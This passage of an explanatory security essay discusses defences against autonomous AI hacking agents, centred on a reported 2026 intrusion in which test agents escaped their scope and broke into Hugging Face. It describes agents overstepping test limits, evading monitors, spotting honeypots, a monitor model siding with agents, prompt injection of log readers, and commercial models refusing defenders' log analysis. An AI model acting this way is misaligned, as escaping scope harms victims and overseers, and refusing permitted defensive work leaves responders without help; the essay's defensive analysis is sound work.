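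In a classic experiment that Ghanem cites, 27 programs that people wrote independently to one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The concern is that copies of one model are even more alike than people are. Ghanem also cites a study of about 331,000 programs written by nine AI models, in which at least 62 per cent had vulnerabilities and the models made broadly the same mistakes. Another study found that models' errors become more alike as the models improve. Ghanem presents the combined effect across building, defending and testing as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured it.

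OpenAI offers an automatic review in which a second model checks an agent's riskier actions before they run. In preliminary experiments on records of the July attack, the review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI ran these experiments after it knew what had happened, so they are weak evidence of how the review would perform in a future attack. The outside investigators got worse results when they used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the agents' transcripts, because it tended to adopt the agents' point of view.

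Choosing a model from another company helps somewhat, but the two models were probably trained on much of the same public text. A program that applies fixed rules, or a mathematical proof about the code, is more independent for the flaws it covers, because neither is trained on that text.

### Connecting weak signals

Defenders need to notice when a barrier fails. An intrusion by many agents can produce many small anomalies without any single obvious alarm. Rob T. Lee, writing for the security training organisation SANS, reports that the early probing of Hugging Face appeared as low-confidence events, each too weak to be passed on to a person.

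Several weak signals can together be strong evidence of an attack. Suppose an attack is under way on one day in 1,000, and some odd event is three times as likely on those days as on others. One such event raises the chance of an attack to about 0.3 per cent, which is too low to justify waking anyone. Seven different such events raise it to about 69 per cent. This calculation works only if the events are independent, since seven alerts set off by one faulty program provide about as much evidence as one.

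Hugging Face's monitoring system did this kind of combining. It uses a language model to separate security events from everyday noise, and the company says that correlating several of these signals revealed the intrusion. The company didn't say how much later its staff or simpler software would have found it, so the case shows that AI-assisted sorting can find such an attack, but not how much difference it made.

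Evron reports in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team* that the company's systems raised alerts but gave them the wrong level of urgency. Such errors matter most at a weekend, and the agents spread through the company's internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face has since set up faster paging, but this helps only if the software marks the right alerts as urgent.

Sorting alerts will get harder as companies run more agents of their own. Evron, who heads the security company Knostic and hosted a briefing by Hugging Face's team, notes that legitimate use of AI agents resembles an attack. A language model may also be too slow to read every event, so some people at the briefing suggested using smaller programs for the first pass. A model that reads logs also reads whatever the attacker has written in them, which makes it a target for prompt injection. A company should therefore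 keep some alarms that follow fixed rules, such as one for any new administrator account.

### Who may switch things off

An alert at three in the morning is little use if the person who receives it needs a director's approval to stop anything. The Cloud Security Alliance published *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which SANS staff helped to write, two weeks after the lockout. According to Lee, one of its authors, it recommends that every AI agent have a named human owner and that somebody be authorised in advance to shut it down.

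OpenAI's on-call staff saw the agents scanning its network on 27 June and let the test continue. If a written rule had said that any unplanned scan stops a test, they would not have had to decide. The rule would sometimes stop useful work unnecessarily, but restarting a test takes only a few hours.

Responders who have the authority to stop agents also need a reliable way to do it. In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family, but on 29 July it found another little-used version still running. It is now building tools that can stop every test of a given type at once.

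Software can respond faster than any person, but an attacker may be able to use an automatic response against the defender. If a company locks an account after five failed logins, an agent can lock out sixty employees with 300 wrong guesses. If the company blocks a network address after an alert, it may also block everyone else who shares that address.

Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, built a safer version in a small laboratory. When a client logged in to a fake system, the login triggered an alert, and a gateway cut off that client's access to protected records even though its credential was still valid. The first refusal came about 0.3 seconds after the login began, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The gateway rejected alerts that were forged, repeated or more than 30 seconds old, so an attacker couldn't easily use it to disconnect another client. The block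 lasted 15 minutes, which gives a person time to investigate and limits the harm if the software made a mistake. However, this was a single run with one attacker and one legitimate client, and real traffic is much messier.

### Decoys

A honeypot is a fake system, and a honeytoken is a fake credential or document. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use either, so any use suggests an intruder. These decoys don't block the attacker, but using one raises an alarm no matter how fast the attacker works.

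The Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem recommends decoys as a main defence. Lee argues that agents can't easily tell real credentials and systems from fake ones, though he advises readers to discount his enthusiasm because he helped write the post-mortem. OpenAI is adding decoys to its research network.

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025), in *Cloak, Honey, Trap*, tested decoys against PentestGPT, an AI hacking tool, with GPT-4o as its model. The tool attacked 11 deliberately vulnerable practice machines, three times each in their original state and three times each after the researchers had planted ten decoys, such as fake credentials and notes about flaws that didn't exist. It managed the initial break-in at least once on seven machines without the decoys and on none with them.

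Ayzenshteyn and colleagues call this a 100 per cent success rate, but the tool had failed to get into four of the machines anyway. They also left the weaknesses unrepaired throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether decoys work better than repairs.

In separate tests, a single decoy worked between 55 and 68 per cent of the time, depending on the model. For many decoys, "worked" meant that the agent added the false information to its notes, which might slow an attack without stopping it.

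They then tried attackers who knew about the decoys. An agent with a warning in its instructions fell for only about 1 per cent of them, down from 84 per cent, but it also rejected 94 per cent of the genuine material. An agent that distrusts nearly everything can't get far. The most balanced version, which combined several detectors, fell for 14 per cent of the decoys and rejected 25 per cent of the genuine material. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues calculate that ten decoys would still catch it 78 per cent of the time:

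$$1 - (1 - 0.142)^{10} \approx 0.78$$

This assumes each decoy fools the agent independently of the others. An agent that has learned to recognise one fake note will probably recognise others by the same author, so the true figure may be much lower.

### Decoys compared with repairs

Ghifiardi's main experiment makes the missing comparison. A small AI model tried to steal records from a mock service in three sets of 20 sessions. In the first set, a page leaked a real key. In the second, Ghifiardi removed the page. In the third, the page offered a fake key that raised an alarm and cut off whoever used it.

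| Condition | Thefts | Attacker detected and cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Real key exposed | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Page removed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Removing the leak prevented every theft, so the decoy could not reduce theft further. The decoy did reveal the attacker, which removing the leak alone did not. With only 20 sessions, the true rate of theft without the leak could still be as high as 16 per cent.

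In an earlier trial, Ghifiardi put decoys beside the leaking page without fixing the leak, and a somewhat larger model ignored them, read the real key and took the records in six requests. An attacker with a working route has no reason to look further. Ghifiardi concludes that decoys belong where an attacker has to look, such as the place where a real key used to be.

Removing one leak was completely effective in this experiment, although Evron says classic security basics and permissions "won't be effective against an agent". The models were small and the service had only one planted weakness, so the experiment can't rule out that a stronger agent would have found another way in. But that would be a reason to make more repairs rather than add decoys, since a decoy does nothing if the agent never touches it.

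Decoys can also catch legitimate agents. In another of Ghifiardi's trials, an agent that already had the correct key fetched the fake one, preferred it and lost its access. Human employees would usually avoid this mistake. A company that uses its own agents should treat contact with a decoy as strong evidence of an attack, but not as proof.

### Whether newer models fall for decoys

The experiments with the clearest numbers used weak models. GPT-4o was old by 2026, and Ghifiardi's two models, with 4 and 9.7 billion parameters, were small enough to run on a personal computer. Ayzenshteyn and colleagues expected their decoys to keep working because language models have to rely on information they can't verify. Newer models have to do this too, but so do people, and people vary a great deal in how easily they are fooled.

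Some tricks are becoming less reliable. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) notes that developers increasingly train models to resist prompt injection, which several early decoys included to confuse an attacking agent. In 2025, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues found that adding prompt injection usually made their decoys less effective, often because the model detected the manipulation.

Attackers can also study widely available honeypots beforehand. *Say Shibboleth* reports that an AI hacking tool called Rouxii identified open-source honeypots in 97 per cent of cases when its instructions contained clues, against 19 per cent without them. This counts against Lee's claim that agents can't easily recognise honeypots. They may not be able to by default, but an attacker can write a page of advice once and give it to every agent.

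The broadest comparison comes from the security company Horizon3.ai, whose *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises a study by Prinos, Brush and Denton. They compared 10,962 decisions by 21 AI models with those of 47 human security testers. *Hacking the Hackers* concludes that deception still works on AI, though for different reasons than on people. Counting decisions doesn't show how often a decoy would reveal or stop a complete attack.

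Researchers are also making decoys more convincing. *AgentTrap* (2026) describes a honeypot, set in an application with a real weakness, that adapts its replies to what the agent has done so far. It can then counterattack the agent. Counterattacks are a bad idea for most companies because an attacker's agent may be working from somebody else's computer. A counterattack on the July agents could have hit the stranger whose application they had taken over.

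Planting a fake key in an old settings file takes almost no effort and is worthwhile even if only some agents take the key, but it is a poor reason to postpone a repair.

### When the AI model refuses to help

After an attack, responders have to work out what the intruder did. At Hugging Face, the filters on commercial models blocked some of this work because the logs contained malicious code. Evron mentions Anthropic's Opus and Fable among those models.

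The responders instead used the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and the company estimates that the analysis took hours rather than the usual days. Schneier quotes the company as saying that GLM-5.2 also helped decipher most of the code the agents had encrypted. Because the model ran in-house, none of the stolen credentials in the logs went to another company.

The refusals put the defenders at a disadvantage, since the agents were running without the usual filters. Hugging Face said this wasn't an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It is hard to see how a filter could make an exception for anyone who claims to be a victim, because attackers can lie about who they are. The operators of GTG-1002, for example, told Claude that they were security testers.

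Providers can vet defenders before an emergency. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives approved defenders fewer refusals when they analyse malware or sort through vulnerabilities. In August 2026 OpenAI added a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that it answered 95 per cent of requests for advanced security work in testing, compared with 1.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 2 per cent for the version available to defenders through another OpenAI programme, Daybreak Blue.

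The jump from 2 to 95 per cent is less relevant to Hugging Face's problem than it looks, because the requests included attackers' tasks such as building exploits and bypassing logins. Responders mostly need a model to read and explain what an attacker has done, and the published figures don't measure that separately.

OpenAI also restricted its next model, Astra, at first giving it only to the US government and companies in the trusted programme, with plans to widen access through Daybreak Blue, according to Fortune's *OpenAI to limit release of its Astra model* (2026). Such lists are unlikely to include an ordinary business such as a furniture wholesaler. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that they cover a few hundred organisations and that the people who draw them up can't anticipate who will be attacked next.

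The wholesaler can still prepare before an attack by choosing an open-weight model, or a security firm that runs one, and testing the model on old logs. Evron adds that the company should set aside money for computing. Renting a machine and testing a model are much easier before a break-in than during one.

### Rebuilding instead of cleaning

The July agents left a lot of misleading evidence. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that they filled logs with thousands of lines of invented text. They also repeated actions that had already succeeded, probably because copies lost track of one another, and alternated between clever moves and commands that made no sense. They left encryption keys behind.

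Some of this helped the defenders by suggesting that the intruder was a group of agents. It also wasted their time, because code from the hacking test was scattered across Hugging Face's machines and they couldn't distinguish it from rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's control of a computer. They ended up rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

Cleaning depends on finding everything. Suppose an intruder has hidden something on ten machines, and an inspection finds it 95 per cent of the time. The chance of missing at least one is

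$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

A careful team would still have a 40 per cent chance of leaving the intruder a way back. If the machines are full of harmless code that looks malicious, inspections also take longer and people make more mistakes. Rebuilding the machines removes the hidden programs whether or not anyone recognises them.

The team should first save copies of the affected machines, since rebuilding destroys the evidence. It also needs to be sure that the copies it rebuilds from are clean, which is difficult if the intruder had access to the system that makes them. Rebuilding leaves stolen credentials valid, so the company has to replace those at the same time. Rebuilding is easiest for companies that already create their machines automatically from a standard copy. A company that has configured its main server by hand for ten years may have nobody who remembers how to rebuild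 it.

### Attacking one's own systems

Defences also weaken over time, as when somebody opens a connection for a test and forgets to close it, or when two individually harmless changes combine to create a weakness. OpenAI recommends that organisations continuously use their own attacking agents to check that the most important rules still hold, such as that no test machine can reach the Internet.

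Testing more often shortens the time a mistake stays open. If a company tests once a year, a mistake made on a random day stays open for an average of six months. With weekly tests, the average is three and a half days. These averages hold only if the test finds the mistake and somebody repairs it straight away.

Many companies can afford the computing. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest simulated network cost $168, so a weekly test at that price would cost about $8,700 a year. A larger network would cost more to test, and somebody has to read the results. The model may also refuse to do the work for an ordinary customer, in which case the company needs either the provider's approval or an open-weight model.

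A test that finds nothing may only mean that the agent was incompetent. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, the attacking agents sent all 90 of their attempts to steal records to an address that didn't exist, so their failure was little evidence that the defence worked. A company can check the agent's competence by planting a harmless weakness. If the agent misses it, a clean result is very weak evidence that the software is secure. It also helps to test with a different model from the one that wrote the software, or at least with some conventional scanners, so that the tester doesn't miss the same flaws as the builder.

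The greatest risk is that the test becomes an attack, as with the July intrusion, which began as a test of hacking ability. The agent's instructions should specify what it may access, but a separate network barrier that the agent can't change must enforce those limits. Testing a copy with invented data is safer than testing the real system, though the copy may lack a forgotten connection that makes the real one vulnerable. Tests on the real system should run while staff are on duty, with a spending limit and a working off switch. The company must also protect the results, because a current list of its weaknesses would save an intruder most of the work.

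Finding flaws is often easier than repairing them. In DARPA's 2025 contest, the automated systems produced acceptable patches for 68 per cent of the planted flaws they found. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and patched 11 of them. A company that takes three months to install other people's patches would probably gain more from installing them faster than from getting a weekly list of new flaws to fix.

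## Is this a new threat model or the old one run faster?

Most of the defences that hold up against AI agents are older than the agents. Saltzer and Schroeder set out least privilege in 1975, and the advice to keep a backup out of an intruder's reach is hardly new either. Security professionals disagree about what an organisation should conclude from this. Their positions come down to two theses:

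- *Continuity*: AI agents use known techniques faster and more cheaply, so an organisation that follows ordinary good practice is still adequately protected.
- *Change*: AI agents have enough speed, scale and persistence to falsify the assumptions behind ordinary good practice, so an organisation that follows it is no longer adequately protected.

The disagreement is over whether good security practice is still enough. Someone who thinks the threat model is new can agree that agents use only known techniques. A report that attackers did nothing new is therefore weak evidence that the old model still holds, although people often cite such reports as decisive.

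### The case for continuity

On 24 November 2026 the UK's NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that many of the attackers were using agentic offensive frameworks, free software that connects a language model to hacking tools and is intended for authorised security tests. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited were new, that their tools gave them nothing a typical attacker lacked, and that best practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. This is strong evidence that the old threat model still applies, because the agency was trying to alarm people at the time.

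Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) supports the same view with evidence from a security company that has more than 625,000 customers. Its analysts found that attackers still need a way in, move laterally, and send stolen data out through channels defenders can watch. In May 2026 the analysts discovered about a dozen AI agents inside a customer's network, writing malicious software and testing it against commercial security products. The agents produced nearly 80 modules with more than 70 ways of avoiding detection, and did in days what would have taken a person weeks, but they took the techniques from published research articles. The agents also recorded near-total success against the security products, but the evidence didn't fully support this.

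The SANS Internet Storm Center diary entry on the July attack likewise concluded that AI changes the economics of attacks and not "their physics". It recommended least privilege, short-lived credentials and closer monitoring of accounts used by programs, all of which predate AI agents. It also offered as reassurance that the strongest models solved only 10 to 20 per cent of exploitation tasks. That figure is out of date, since GPT-6 Astra has solved 42 per cent of ExploitGym. The conclusion can still hold, because an intruder with a better exploit still has to find the customer database and copy it.

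AI is also unlikely to fundamentally change what hostile groups want, according to *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), part of the NCSC's annual review. That seems right for human attackers, but it doesn't cover agents that attack someone unintentionally.

The weak point in this case is the assumption that companies are adequately protected against attacks that good practice would prevent. Suppose a company has 1,000 keys, servers and settings to look after and gets 99 per cent of them right, leaving ten wrong. A person with time to check 50 at random has about a 40 per cent chance of finding any of the ten, but an agent that checks everything finds them all. If the agent breaks in with an old key, investigators can truthfully say that good practice would have prevented it, because somebody should have deleted the key, even though 99 per cent is an excellent record. The NCSC made a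 similar point when it described agents as exhaustive searchers that can find a forgotten key in minutes.

Attackers also have reason to use old weaknesses even if they could find new ones, because finding a new flaw takes more work than using a known one, and plenty of organisations leave known flaws open. The lack of novelty in these attacks may therefore be due more to the victims' weak defences than to limits on what the agents can do.

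### The case for change

OpenAI made the most direct case for a new threat model in its August 2026 technical report on the Hugging Face attack. It advised organisations to stop assuming that a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, proceeds in a straight line, or is limited by the attackers' attention and ability to coordinate. Agents can carry on from one task to the next and build on each other's discoveries. They can also combine flaws, credentials and permissions into attack routes that people miss when they assess each weakness separately. OpenAI expects criminals to copy and improve on groups of agents like those in the July attack, and calls this a credible near-term threat to companies.

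OpenAI's evidence comes mainly from one incident, in which most of the agents ran on an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. The company also sells AI and recommends that defenders use more of it. It calls the systems its agents broke into "hardened", which is generous given that the network assigned the wrong urgency to its own alerts. These points make the forecast about criminals less certain, but they don't refute the three recommendations, which are based on what the agents did.

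The same report concedes that groups of agents "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions" and that the fundamentals matter as much as ever. OpenAI can hold both views because many security practices include a time limit or schedule, even if it is unwritten. For example, a company may install patches within a month, review permissions once a year and answer alerts on the next working day. It settled on those timings, deliberately or by habit, when its attackers were people.

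A defense that depends on responding in time can fail abruptly when attackers get faster, even if their techniques stay the same. For example, a two-day response fails once intruders need only two days instead of 20.

Governments have started to change their patching deadlines. On 10 June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to patch the most dangerous flaws, and cited AI as a reason. According to Sophos, attackers that month exploited a flaw in a widely used security product within 24 hours after someone published a demonstration of the exploit. An agency that took the full three days to patch could have complied with the new rule and still been attacked before it finished.

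Britain's NCSC changed its emphasis within a week. On 1 December, after OpenAI's Astra models had beaten the Zero Energy test network, it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that the agency now considers any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier probably out of date, and wants Internet-facing systems patched "within hours (rather than days)". The agency also acknowledged that its advice was not new. It has therefore kept its principles but shortened its timetable, which fits the thesis that the threat model has changed better than its November statement did.

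### What the field reports count

Reports of real attacks should help decide between the theses, but they count very different things and identify AI involvement in different ways.

In May 2026, the Google Threat Intelligence Group reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but only for someone who already had a valid password. The criminals had planned to use it on many victims, and Google thinks its discovery of the exploit may have prevented that.

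Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which was full of explanatory comments, followed a textbook layout and included an invented severity score. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the script but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked for the code. Google points out that language models are good at noticing this kind of flaw, an exception in the login rules that contradicted the developer's evident intention. Conventional scanners mostly look for crashes and unsafe input.

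Google draws on the break-ins its Mandiant business investigates, the use of its Gemini model, and its own research. It would easily miss an attacker who used another company's model against a victim that never called Mandiant. An attacker who deleted the comments would also be harder to count. In September Google described agents that had collected thousands of credentials in under six hours, but it still hadn't seen a fully autonomous attack on a real target. These reports show what some attackers can do, but not how common it is.

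The evidence on attack frequency looks contradictory at first. In late September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since June, but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts still hadn't seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being discovered. Three weeks later, the NCSC announced a marked rise.

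All three statements can be true. If criminals replace their old scripts with agents, attacks that use AI rise steeply from almost nothing while the total stays the same. The NCSC also relies on organisations to report incidents, which takes time. Publicity may also affect the figures, because organisations recognise a tool more often once they know what it looks like.

The US warnings have similar problems. On 5 December the FBI said that attackers had been running campaigns with autonomous AI tools since at least October against governments, police forces and other important services around the world. Skinner (2026) explains in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) has "super intelligence" in its title because an executive order requires that term in place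 of "artificial intelligence". The term doesn't mean the attackers have anything beyond ordinary AI models.

The FBI's warning gives no number of attacks and names no victims or culprits. It lists signs of an agent at work, including fast decisions, rapid changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found credentials. A script can also act fast, so the changed requests are the best of these signs. For ARTEX, a free framework that appears in much of the warning, investigators can also search network traffic for the tool's name. This finds careless attackers, but the FBI warns that others may disguise the identifying text.

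CISA went further that week, saying it had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks in the United States. According to The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026), the agency gave no count and didn't separate attempts from break-ins. Those two numbers can differ greatly. In one October campaign that used ARTEX, attackers targeted more than 200 organisations and planted malicious software at nine. CISA also said the frameworks changed the tempo of attacks but not the techniques. The Hacker News adds that human attackers still chose the targets in the campaigns documented so far.

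The most concrete figures are counts of ARTEX control panels open to the Internet. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reproduces an earlier FBI alert, which said researchers had found over 1,600 in early November. The Hacker News cites a count of 8,427 between June and late November, of which 7,596 first appeared after ARTEX came down from its original site on 8 October. The larger figure covers almost six months, so it probably includes many panels that had disappeared by November. Some panels belong to researchers and authorised testers, and neither count includes panels behind a firewall. Still, the figures are good evidence that taking down a free tool doesn't stop people from using it.

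Official counts may also miss most uses of AI in attacks. Sophos could prove AI was used in the May case only because the attacker had left the agents' working environment on a machine that its analysts could examine. In many break-ins the use of AI leaves no trace in the victim's records, and Sophos thinks the true share of attacks that use it is higher than any security company can prove. Sophos also found that fully autonomous campaigns had not been confirmed at scale, and that some criminals on underground forums still dismiss AI altogether.

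Several agencies with different sources noticed an increase in attacks with AI agents at about the same time, so I think these attacks did become more common in the autumn of 2026. Nobody knows by how much. None of these reports shows whether well-run organisations suffered more break-ins, which is where the two theses differ.

### Who gains when both sides have better tools

Defenders can use AI as well, and some people expect them to benefit more in the end. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, 2019) examines the more general question of what happens when both sides invest more. In its simple models of cyberattacks and of ground invasions, extra investment favours the attacker while investment is low, and the defender once it is high enough.

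A simplified example shows why. A program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender search it separately, and each finds any given flaw with probability $p$. The defender repairs whatever it finds, so the attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed. On average there are

$$100 \times p \times (1-p)$$

of these. If each side finds 10 per cent of the flaws, the attacker has 9 to use. With better tools each side finds half, and the attacker has 25. With better tools still, each finds 99 per cent and the attacker has about one. Both sides had the same tools throughout, but the attacker gained from the early improvements and lost from the later ones.

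The example assumes that a defender who finds a flaw also repairs it in time. If the defender repairs only a share $f$ of the flaws it finds before the attacker uses them, the average becomes

$$100 \times p \times (1 - fp)$$

| Share of flaws each side finds | All repaired in time | 80% repaired in time | Half repaired in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 38 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 50 |
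| 99% | 1 | 21 | 50 |

If the defender repairs half or fewer of the flaws in time, every improvement in search tools helps the attacker. Moody's found that the median repair time for exploited flaws was 87 days, so an attacker who moves within three months will find that defenders have repaired about half of them at most. Whether AI eventually favours defenders may therefore depend less on how well it finds flaws than on how quickly people install the repairs.

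Real attackers and defenders also aren't equally good at finding flaws. A software maker has its own source code, can search it before release, and can protect every customer with one fix. This is the best argument that defenders can find flaws first, and there are signs that they are doing so. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, said in November that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the Linux project had patched more than a thousand in its core software in one month. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) describes an open letter with more than 100 signatories that urges organisations to use the time before attackers catch up.

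But a thousand repairs don't protect anyone who hasn't installed them. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a surge of urgent updates. A company that could barely keep up with its old workload may fall behind as software makers get better at finding flaws. In the example, this means a higher $p$ and a lower $f$.

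Dave Chismon, also of the NCSC, thinks the obstacle is deeper than workload. As Martin reports, he argues that attack suits automation because it has a clear measure of success, which is whether the exploit works, and a failed attempt usually does the attacker little harm. A defender works on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off every employee who works from home. Defenders also have trouble telling whether an action succeeded, because when nothing happens, the attack might have been stopped or there might not have been one. Somebody therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, and Chismon concludes that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

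His argument is convincing for changes to a company's live systems. It is less convincing for software makers, who can run a repaired program through thousands of tests before anyone depends on it. Defenders can also begin with uses that are easy to undo. The NCSC suggests judging each automatic action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility, which would allow an agent to summarise threat reports long before anyone let it rewrite firewall rules.

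Andrew Lohn's *Anticipating AI's Impact on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) found that AI helps attackers in some parts of the contest and defenders in others, and that defenders can take steps to improve their odds. Considering each part separately therefore seems better than looking for a single balance for the whole Internet.

The furniture wholesaler will probably be safer wherever someone else maintains its software. If its email provider uses AI to find and repair a flaw, the wholesaler benefits without doing anything. But if the maker of its old stock-control program has gone out of business, nobody will repair that program. Suppliers also won't search the wholesaler's own network for forgotten keys and careless settings. The wholesaler would have to pay for that search itself, while an attacker can run one on thousands of companies and keep whatever turns up.

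The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed to AI that finds longstanding weaknesses. The open letter lists hospitals among those at risk. I expect defenders to gain most in popular software that updates itself, and attackers to gain most, for some years at least, from neglected systems and local mistakes. Judging by the NCSC's November statement, attackers are already concentrating on those systems and mistakes.

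### Where the theses agree and how to separate them

Much of the dispute depends on what "ordinary good practice" means. If it means a list of principles, such as patching software and limiting permissions, both theses lead to nearly the same list. NI Cyber Security Centre's *How Frontier AI Is Changing Cybersecurity* includes both views, telling businesses that attacking them has become easier and that strong fundamentals will keep them resilient. If good practice means patching within hours, as the NCSC now asks, the continuity thesis may well be true, but very few organisations meet that standard. If it means what a well-run company was doing in 2025, the change thesis looks more likely to be right.

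To find out, somebody could follow organisations that keep to a fixed standard and count the serious break-ins each year. Britain's Cyber Essentials scheme, which certifies basic security measures, would be a reasonable place to start. With invented figures, the theses predict the following:

| Break-ins per 10,000 organisations | Before agents | Later, under continuity | Later, under change |
|---|---|---|---|
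| Organisations that meet the standard | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Organisations that don't | 200 | 800 | 800 |

In the last column, organisations that meet the standard still have a tenth as many break-ins as the others. A study that compared the two groups only at the end would find that good practice works, but would miss that break-ins had quadrupled among the organisations that followed it. The study has to compare break-ins over time, using the same standard throughout. It should also count events that are hard to overlook, such as ransomware, because certified organisations may be better at noticing quiet intrusions.

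Stealth would be another sign that the threat model is new. The NCSC finds that current frameworks are noisy and easy to detect, but warns that future ones may not be. If investigators start finding agents that have been inside well-monitored networks for months, the monitoring that good practice relies on will no longer be enough.

The nearest thing to an experiment so far is Zero Energy, a network that followed many recommended practices. Constantin reports that it took five months to design, build and secure, and that OpenAI's Astra models beat it the first time AISI used it. This is evidence that the threat model has changed for keeping intruders out. But nobody was defending the network, and the NCSC said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. The NCSC also expected such attacks to be detectable, though detection helps only if somebody responds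 in time.

A better experiment would put defenders on the network and vary one practice at a time. AISI could run the same attack against a team that responds within ten minutes, an hour, a day and two days, then repeat it with patches that are a day, a week and a month old. If the attacker's success rises only slightly as the team slows down, ordinary practice leaves enough margin, which supports the view that this is the old threat model run faster. If success jumps from rare to nearly certain somewhere between an hour and a day, any organisation that responds too slowly to avoid that jump needs a new threat model, even if the attacker uses only techniques that its staff have seen before.
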